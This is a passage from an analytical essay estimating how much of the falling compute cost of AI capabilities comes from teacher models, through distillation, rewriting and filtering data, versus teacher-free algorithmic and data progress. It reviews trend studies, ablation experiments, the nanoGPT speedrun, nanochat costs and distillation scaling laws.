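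The slopes range from 2× a year at one threshold to about 30,000× at another. The highest is at the threshold of 45, where xAI's Grok 3 set the first record in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, used far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in a week. Leaving out that threshold would lower his weighted mean from 57× to about 25×. The median is more stable. When he removed both Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×.

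Errors in the compute estimates also tend to push the result up. The method selects the lowest compute figure at each threshold, so a model can set a false record if Epoch AI has underestimated its compute. A few such errors led to rates of around 200× in early versions of the analysis, before Scher corrected them. After weighing this and other evidence, he settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

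Scher's figures exclude the compute used to train a teacher and generate its answers, and mostly exclude the student's post-training. He measured what MIRI calls "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. He distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, and gives distillation and synthetic data as reasons catching up might be faster.

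Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6× a year by a less direct route. They began by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high setting, 2.65.

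They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes made with the same recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, provided enough of these, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

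This estimate depends entirely on those 12 Llama models. The first two generations give 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and with statistical error the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, which comes closer to following the most efficient developers. This raises the central estimate to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

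### Leaving out the distilled models

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of a model's final training run. A distilled model also benefits from compute used outside that run, by its developer or by someone else. According to Scher, an appendix that includes the distilled models gives similar results. This comparison is the closest thing in the trend data to a direct test of how much teacher models matter.

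That would be important if the excluded models were the only ones with teachers. But developers often don't disclose whether they used one, as the same appendix acknowledges. Suppose a teacher cuts the compute a model needs by a factor of four, and all the models labelled "distilled" really had one. If half of the other models also had a teacher and their developers never said so, the average difference between the groups would shrink from 4× to 2×. If nine in ten did, it would be 1.15×. More generally,

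measured difference = (true difference)^(p − q)

where p is the proportion of models labelled "distilled" that had a teacher, q is the same proportion among the rest, and the average is taken on a log scale. Wrong labels in either direction pull the result towards 1.

The test would be weak even with perfect labels. The 6× estimate follows models that were the most capable in existence when they came out. Such models rarely have a stronger teacher, so excluding distilled models can't change the slope much. Distilled models should be more common among the models with the highest capability for their compute, so excluding them would remove more models from the 9× estimate. But the ranges are so wide that a teacher effect of 2× a year would be hard to see in either estimate.

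Teachers could also affect the estimate through k. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the high result from Llama 3.1 and noted that, to their knowledge, its smaller models were not distilled. If Meta had used its largest model to train the smaller ones, the smaller models would score too well for their compute. This would make the benefit of extra compute look too small, so k would be too low and the estimate of yearly progress too high. Dropping distilled models from the trend in b wouldn't correct the error in k.

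Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled, because developers will normally use existing models to build the next ones and a measure of catch-up should include that. He is right for his question, which is how soon others will have the resources to match today's capabilities. A forecast of that should count every means available to them, including teachers. This measure is C₀ / C₁ from the earlier formula, with both terms measured in training compute.

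Ho and colleagues drop students from the data, which comes closer to measuring how fast compute requirements would fall if developers had only their own methods (N₀ / N₁). That rate matters for progress at the frontier, and for a world in which companies close off their best models. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI staff's access to Claude. But dropping students doesn't show what they would have cost without a teacher. The remaining models come from developers who chose not to distil, or didn't say that they had, and those developers may differ from the rest in budget and skill.

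The ratio of Scher's 16× to Ho and colleagues' 6×, about 2.7×, is not a reliable estimate of yearly growth in the teacher factor because the two figures differ in too many other ways. They use different indexes and periods, and Scher follows the cheapest model at each level, while the 6× figure is based on the most capable. Changing the method alone can shift the estimate a good deal. In another appendix, Ho and colleagues tried a method much like Scher's and got a median of about 10×, with values from 2× to 400×.

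### One pair of models and one forecast

To check his trend, Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10²³, 11 times less, and did clearly better on benchmarks in its reasoning mode. At that rate, training compute would fall about 46× in a year, close to his weighted mean.

However, Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 lists the newer model among the smaller ones that the company post-trained by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. The newer model is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while the older model uses all 72 billion. The comparison therefore shows that catching up can be fast, but not how fast it would have been without a teacher.

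Scher also compared the two base models, before post-training, and found them very close in capability. The newer one thus matched the older with about an eleventh of the compute before the larger Qwen3 models had taught it anything. It had still learned from other models, since Alibaba had used its own Qwen2.5 models to write part of the pretraining text, but those were older models and not the frontier models of the day. At least in this case, a large reduction in training compute didn't need a frontier teacher. The newer model's lead after post-training could come from distillation, from learning to reason at length, or from both.

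The newer model was trained with one-eleventh of the older model's compute, but running it on the tests in the index cost about eleven times as much. It wrote about 60 million output tokens to complete them, while the older model wrote 8.5 million. At the prices Scher thinks most representative, those tokens cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older. However, he expects that the newer model costs a provider less per token than its price suggests.

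Scher also made a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. A critic who doubted his method expected 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth as much.

The forecast's date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, and a score of 65 no longer represents the same performance. Current scores therefore can't show whether the forecast was right. Checking it would require running the old set of tests on recent small models whose training compute is known. Even then, Scher's 80% interval was so wide that any fall from twofold to two-hundredfold would count as a success. The forecast also allows models with teachers, so a correct prediction wouldn't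 show how much the teachers contributed.

### Inflated scores and hidden differences between developers

All of these estimates assume that two models with the same benchmark score are equally capable. If benchmarks overstate the capability of distilled models, as Epoch AI warns, the error directly biases the estimated share of the cost decline that depends on teachers, because it affects the models that had teachers.

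Even a small error of this kind matters. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini has a capability of 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4 at 1.60. If GPT-4o-mini's true capability in everyday use were 0.1 lower, which is less than the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, making up the gap would take about 1.8 times as much training compute (e^(0.1 / 0.168), with k at 0.168). An overestimate that is the same for models at the start and end of a period cancels out of the trend, but one that grows as distillation spreads is mistaken for progress.

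Zhu audited benchmarks for signs that models had seen the questions during training, which gives some idea of how sensitive such estimates are. Ten older benchmarks link the early and late parts of Zhu's capability scale, and nine had enough data to test. On six of the nine, models from different years scored differently even when their overall capability was equal. Exposure to the questions would explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

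Removing those six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated fall in price slowed by 0.17 to 0.51 a year in logs, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error, and the smallest of these changes could be due to chance. Across all the choices Zhu tried, prices fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 a year. The ranking can stay almost the same while the price trend changes because only the trend depends on the distances between models. The audit doesn't separate distilled models from others, so it can't show how much of the inflation is due to teachers.

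Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much compute or data to use knowing how good their own methods are, while outside researchers lack that knowledge. This can bias estimates of algorithmic progress, and better benchmarks wouldn't fix it. Whitfill discusses an earlier study of 2012 to 2023, which estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about 3× a year, but the argument applies to almost any estimate from released models.

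In simplified form, Whitfill writes a model's prediction error L as

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − g × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

where B is a constant, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year and Y₀ the starting year, β is the benefit from more data and g the improvement over time. The last term, ε, is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Progress in data efficiency is g / β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it.

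If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes the methods' gains to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The opposite happens if better methods let developers use less data. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of +0.5 between ε and ln D produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

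It isn't known which case is more common. Experiments that hold the methods constant put β at about 0.37, while the earlier study estimated it at about 0.04 from released models. At first glance, this suggests the earlier study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill warns that the two figures could differ for many other reasons, and the earlier study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data.

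A teacher could plausibly cause the second kind of bias. A developer who distils can reach a target score with less compute and data than a competitor who doesn't, and outsiders often can't tell which one used a teacher. Estimates that pool their models would then overstate how fast methods improved without teachers. Ho and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating k within model families that share a recipe, but their trend in b is still affected by developers' choices.

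Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment in which researchers control the compute or the methods. The alternative is to find an event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods. For measuring the effect of teachers, the equivalent would be a sudden loss of access to teacher models that affected developers regardless of how good their own methods were. Anthropic's measures against distillation don't qualify, because they most affect the developers who were collecting the most outputs.

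## Algorithmic gains measured on fixed data, and their dependence on scale

Researchers can train an old design and a new one on the same text instead of comparing models that developers chose to build. If people wrote all of that text and no other model supplies probabilities or grades, neither design has a teacher, so the teacher factor is 1 for both. Any saving in compute then counts toward S, the teacher-free software factor. Adding up such savings gives a lower bound on S, and so an upper bound on the teacher share, provided the savings are as large in commercial models as in the experiment.

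The training text also has to predate chatbots. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues used C4, a collection of web pages from 2019. They found that the largest algorithmic gains depend heavily on the size of the training run, so results from small experiments may not hold for commercial models.

### Explaining a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

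L = A / (N × e^(a × t))^α + B / (D × e^(b × t))^β

Here L is a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, on Wikipedia articles and a standard set of newspaper text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. A and B are constants, while α and β set how much a model gains from more parameters and more data. Because of the exponential terms, the same N and D give a lower loss each year. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a + b) a year. In the fit, the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

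Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 22,000× over the period, but this figure is uncertain. If the compute needed halved every eight months for 11 years, the gain would be about 93,000×. The ends of the interval for the halving time, about 14 and 5 months, would give about 700× and 90 million×. Strong teacher models were scarce before 2023, so they probably contributed little to the total.

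To see where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss on unseen text. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from rescaling the network's internal numbers to a stable range before each layer instead of after it. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters during training, saved 1.67×. A better way of encoding word order saved 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) saved 1.17×. Changing how the training step size varies over a run made less than 5% difference.

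These savings overlap. Judging by their separate effects, four of the newer components should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but a transformer with the older versions of all four needed only 1.33× as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the older parts worked better with each other than with modern ones. The 1.33× figure comes from lines fitted through many training runs, while individual runs give 2.7×, so the combined gain is uncertain by about a factor of two.

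They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. At this size, the LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute. For improvements they didn't test, published estimates of the gains are about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together, these four gains multiply to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

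### A gain that grows with compute

Most of the missing factor may come from the size of the training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted each kind of network with

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improves faster as compute grows. To bring the loss to 3.4 above the minimum, the LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the transformer. To bring it to 2.5 above the minimum, it needed 29×. On these fits, the transformer's advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

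A second change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, depends on scale in a different way. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at moderate compute budgets, but the results differ more at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using published formulas, without testing it experimentally. They also had to assume that developers followed each rule while it was current, which is unclear for many models.

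They then extrapolated both changes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the total, including 2× for mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000×, or a factor of 28 below 93,000×. It was 6,930× in the paper's first version. Revised experiments and fits halved it but barely changed the share from the two scale-dependent changes, which had been 89%.

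### What this means for cheap replication

For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same accounting gives a gain of only about 20× over the whole period. Moore's law would give 32× in ten years. Developers of small models therefore got little from the scale-dependent changes. If their models improved as fast as large ones, more of the improvement must have come from data, teachers or methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

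Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) makes a similar comparison with figures from the paper's first version. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× for developers whose compute grew with the trend, but only 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for almost all of the 155×.

That switch matters even less for the recent fall in costs. A developer who reached a given score in 2023 used a transformer, and so did one who reached it more cheaply in 2025, so the transformer's advantage cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers.

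Without the two scale-dependent changes, the paper accounts for only 2.6× of progress. If all of it came between the transformer's introduction in 2017 and 2023, that is less than 1.2× a year. The trend studies found that training compute for a fixed capability fell by 6× a year or more. They covered later years and used benchmarks instead of loss, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the difference is large enough that teachers could have contributed a lot, alongside better data, reinforcement learning and newer designs. The paper's accounting doesn't show how to divide the remainder among them.

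There is less room for cheaper copies of large models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose base version matched an older model with an eleventh of the training compute, still took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 60 times the paper's 2023 budget and several hundred million times the compute of its smallest experiments. A scale-dependent gain depends on the capability the developer wants to reach. Someone who copies a model that originally took 10²⁵ FLOP gets the gain that applies at 10²⁵, even if the copy needs only 10²⁴.

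Newer methods may save a lot at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought cites one study that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰, with the gain growing with compute in both. These estimates differ too much to settle the size of the gain. If Qwen3-30B-A3B's mixture-of-experts design gave a 7× gain, it would explain about 80% (on a log scale) of the elevenfold saving without any contribution from a teacher model.

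Even the modest improvements to the transformer since 2017 could save proportionally more compute in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues treat them as independent of scale because the scaling exponents are so close, 0.089 for the old-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Extrapolating that small difference to 10²⁴ FLOP would raise the saving from 1.33× to roughly 3×. This is weak evidence because the extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude, but it shows that a gain that looks constant in small experiments need not be constant at commercial scale.

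### Objections to the estimate

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, takes scale dependence seriously but criticises the extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs in the paper's first version used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget, and the degree of scale dependence could change over that range. The current version includes a test of how much this matters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed.

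The paper's curves fit the measured points closely, and an independent study of transformers found similar exponents. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs. But other studies found that a network's design hardly affects the exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for the larger share of the total gain in every variant they tried, so that finding is much more certain than the size of the total. The uncertainty about LSTMs hardly matters for the fall in costs since 2023.

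Another weakness is that buyers care about what a model can do, not about its loss, and an improvement might raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, so small models gained little from better recipes on benchmarks as well as on loss.

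Patel and Han found that better datasets saved 12×. The accounting by Gundlach and colleagues is weakest on data, because they ran no experiments on it and left it out of their 3,360×. They allowed up to 3× for data, based on a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, but the same study claimed 10× for its own new dataset. The 12× result fits better with Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). However, it doesn't separate the effect of teachers from other causes, because a trained classifier selected the pages in the newest dataset.

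The two savings also overlap, although Patel and Han call them mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their joint estimate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 3.7× and 12× gives 44×. Multiplying separately measured gains would therefore overstate teacher-free progress and understate the remainder attributed to teachers.

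The gains from better data and better network design may also change in opposite directions with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. A plausible reason, given by Patel and Han, is that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. They add that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large runs from failing, a benefit that comparisons of small runs don't measure.

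Critics have also pointed to methods missing from the experiments. One commenter listed dozens that recent Chinese models use, and estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives a gain of about 2×. Hans Gundlach replied that these methods are important but came after 2023, and that the paper set out to explain an estimate that ends in 2023. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means that the small gains in the paper don't account for methods developed since then.

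Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is probably the most important omission. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought expects this gain to depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from rewards, but notes that nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

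### The nanoGPT speedrun

A public contest, hosted in the code repository *Modded-NanoGPT*, provides a longer record of progress on fixed data. Entrants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is the loss that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reached in 2024 after training a 124-million-parameter copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 for 45 minutes.

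By January 2025 the NanoGPT speedrun record was 3 minutes, and later that year it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In May 2026 three Yale students reached 81.2 seconds, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). Dozens of their ideas failed before they found one that saved 0.6 seconds.

The total speed-up is about 33×. FineWeb probably contains some chatbot output, but Karpathy's run and the record runs all used data from it, so teacher models can't explain the speed-up.

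Part of the speed-up comes from using the chips better, for example by storing some numbers at lower precision, and doesn't reduce the number of operations. We can roughly separate out this part using an early version of the contest code, which reached the target after 2.67 billion tokens, while the standard program hadn't reached it after 10 billion. Since both trained models of about the same size, the number of operations fell by a factor of at least 3.7. Even small runs, of roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, can therefore gain a good deal without a teacher. But the starting program wasn't highly tuned, and entrants have fitted their methods so closely to one small model that the methods may help larger ones less.

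Progress has also slowed. The time fell 15× by January 2025 but only 2.2× in the next 16 months. A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs on this track and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

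In this case frontier models helped lower the cost of training without teaching the model being trained. The teacher factor doesn't include this kind of help. If such help became important, costs could depend on frontier models even with a teacher share of zero.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot, holds capability fixed but not data. In January 2026 he reported that it had slightly beaten the original GPT-2 on CORE, an average of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, for about $73. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000. The fall is nearly 600-fold, or 2.5× a year, and his figures allow a first split:

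| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 Google TPU v3 | 8 Nvidia H100 | |
| Hours | 168 | 3.04 | |
| Chip-hours | 5,376 | 24.3 | 221× |
| Price per chip-hour | $8 | $3 | 2.7× |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | 589× |

The lower price of a chip-hour accounts for 2.7× of the fall in cost. The other 221× combines faster chips with better software and data, which can't be separated using these figures because they don't include the number of operations in either run. If an H100 did ten times as much useful work per hour as a TPU v3, software and data would account for 22×, or 48% of the fall on a log scale. If it did only three times as much, they would account for 74×, or 67%. One reader of Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, asked him to document the data mixture and the number of tokens to make the comparison more rigorous.

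Nanochat changed both software and data, so their effects are hard to separate. The experiment by Patel and Han offers a rough guide, since it starts from GPT-2's recipe and an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They found that improving the data saved about three times as much compute as improving the recipe. If the same holds for nanochat, better data accounted for most of the gain that didn't come from hardware.

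The change in data also introduced a teacher model, which was used to select nanochat's pretraining data but not to write it. For GPT-2, OpenAI had relied on human judgement, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Karpathy's January run used FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb. Hugging Face researchers made it by having Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B rate a sample of pages for educational value, then training a classifier on the ratings to choose the rest. Llama 3 70B dates from April 2024 and was well behind the frontier by January 2026.

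The $73 is therefore not the cost of matching GPT-2 without a teacher. As with the price trends, the part of the cost decline not due to hardware is a rough upper limit on the teacher share. Here that limit is 48% or 67%, depending on which of the two assumptions about chip speed is used. A much closer estimate would come from training the same program on FineWeb without the educational filter and measuring how much more compute it needs to reach GPT-2's score.

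## Pretraining experiments with and without teacher data

Beren Millidge, writing from experience in the field, argues that a large fraction of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is better data. Forecasters often divide AI progress into more compute and better algorithms, and credit algorithms with everything that compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks the only recent algorithmic changes with a large effect are reinforcement learning on checkable answers and midtraining, and that both depend on having the right data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says uses almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better because Alibaba trained it on more data that was also much closer to what benchmarks test.

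Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence. Patel and Han have since run a test close to the one he proposed. They combined old and new recipes with old and new data, and the data made the larger difference. But better data can come from people rather than a teacher. Millidge notes that AI companies pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and he estimates that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenue of around $1 billion. Human-written data counts toward S, the teacher-free software factor, while data that a model writes or selects can raise the teacher factor.

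Telling the two apart requires training the same model with and without a teacher's help, starting from the same source text, and measuring how much more compute the version without a teacher needs to reach the same result. That version should still get the best data processing available without a teacher. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger teachers would show whether the teacher has to be near the frontier. Researchers have done parts of this for three of the ways a teacher can contribute to pretraining: providing probabilities for the model to imitate, rewriting text and filtering text.

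### Imitating the teacher's probabilities

Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, the collection of web pages from 2019. Each student learned only from its teacher's probabilities for the next token, not from the token that actually came next. The researchers varied the student's size and training data under fixed teachers, then varied the teachers while holding the students fixed. They summarised the results in a law:

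L_S = L_T + G × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

G = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a large enough student matches its teacher. G represents how hard the teacher is to imitate. A better teacher has a lower L_T, which lowers the first term of the law but raises G. This trade-off is how the law produces the capacity gap described earlier. The law predicts the measured losses to within about 1%.

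The law depends on the teacher only through its loss, so a small teacher that has trained for a long time is as useful as a larger one with the same loss. The small teacher also takes less compute to run, which matters because the teacher has to process every token the student trains on. Ordinary training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running a teacher adds about 2 FLOP for each of the teacher's parameters. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute per training token, and one ten times the student's size more than quadruples it. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

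Distillation beats ordinary training at equal compute only when the compute used to train the teacher isn't all counted against a single student, and only up to a certain compute budget. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does at least as well because, with enough text, it produces the best model possible at that size. A student that imitates a teacher gets there only if the teacher is exactly right for it. Companies have had mixed results with distillation in pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Minitron models among the successes, but also one report in which distillation produced less capable models.

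A student can also need less data without needing less compute. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students on varying amounts of data, one on a teacher's outputs and the other on the correct answers. Most experiments used image classifiers, but some used small language models trained on books. The students trained on a teacher's outputs needed roughly a third as much data to reach the same performance.

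Learning from a teacher helped most when the student had much less data than the teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, students with a tenth of the teacher's data got 35% right when they learned from the correct labels and 61% when they learned from the teacher. With all of the data, the scores were 74% and 77%. A teacher seems most useful for passing on what it learned from data that the student never sees. If so, a developer who can collect as much web text as the teacher's developer did would gain less from using a teacher.

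Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured compute for one small language model with three teachers, the smallest of which was the same size as the student. With two of the teachers, distillation took more compute than ordinary training, even without counting the compute used to train the teachers. This can happen because, by the rough compute estimates above, a teacher six times the student's size uses enough compute to cancel out a threefold saving in data.

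### The energy bill

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured electricity instead of FLOP. (Katherine Lambert is not the Lambert cited earlier.) They studied fine-tuning, not pretraining, but their accounting method applies to both. They trained three students from the open OLMo 2 family in three ways: on existing datasets, on the probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and on answers the teacher wrote. The score is the average share of the teacher's benchmark performance that the student reached.

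| Student | Existing data | Teacher's probabilities | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.0 kWh, score 0.69 | 16.9 kWh, score 0.70 | 16.7 kWh, score 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, score 0.90 | 28.4 kWh, score 0.78 | 28.3 kWh, score 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, score 0.99 | 42.5 kWh, score 0.82 | 40.7 kWh, score 0.85 |

The teacher added 6 to 10 kWh in every case, which more than doubled the energy used for the smallest student but increased it by less than a quarter for the largest. If ten students shared the same teacher outputs, the teacher would add about 1 kWh per student. Sharing wouldn't help the two larger students, though, because they scored worse with the teacher than without it.

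At least for mathematics, this experiment compared existing answers from a strong teacher with newly generated ones from a weaker teacher. The existing answers came from DeepSeek's R1, a far larger model than the 32-billion-parameter teacher, and Lambert and Luccioni didn't count the energy R1 used to write them. Their results are therefore better evidence about the value of reusing old teacher outputs than about the effect of doing without a teacher.

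### Rewriting web text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), with 100 million to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2023, to rewrite raw web pages as either Wikipedia-style prose or questions with answers. They also had it write textbook chapters, using the web pages only as a source of topics.

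At the larger data budgets, training on a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds raw web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on raw text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on raw text, and training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse results. A model with textbooks as a third of its data overtook one trained on raw text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model with two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. A finer search found that the best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

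Raw web text was closest to the tests in word frequencies, yet it gave worse results than the mixes, so the benefit of rewriting doesn't seem to come from making the training text more like the test text. Kang and colleagues suspect a trade-off between the higher quality of rewritten text and the greater variety of raw text.

Kang and colleagues also estimated the lowest loss each mix could reach with unlimited parameters and data. Almost every mix containing synthetic text had a lower limit than raw web text. If those estimates are right, a developer using only raw web text could never reach some losses at any cost, and the teacher factor at those losses would be infinite. Busbridge and colleagues, however, found that ordinary training always catches up. The results probably differ because Busbridge's team tested its models on the same kind of text it trained them on, while Kang's team tested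 on other kinds. Kang's limits therefore also reflect how poorly raw web text prepares a model for those tests. Better-chosen human text might lower the limit as well.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times overstates the teacher factor, because a developer without a teacher would at least have filtered the web text. It also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. Training a student with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion FLOP per token. A rewriter with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion FLOP for each token it reads and the same for each token it writes. If a third of the training text is rewritten, each rewritten token is used once, and the new pages are as long as the old ones, rewriting adds about 9 billion FLOP per training token. Including this compute reduces the speed-up to between 2 and 4 times. For a student with 30 billion parameters, rewriting would add only about 5%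 to the training compute.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondWeb*, report a similar speed-up, measured by benchmark accuracy instead of loss. They work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of 60% ordinary web text from the RedPajama collection and 40% rewritten text. After 23.2 billion tokens, its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks matched that of the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama alone, a speed-up of 7.7 times.

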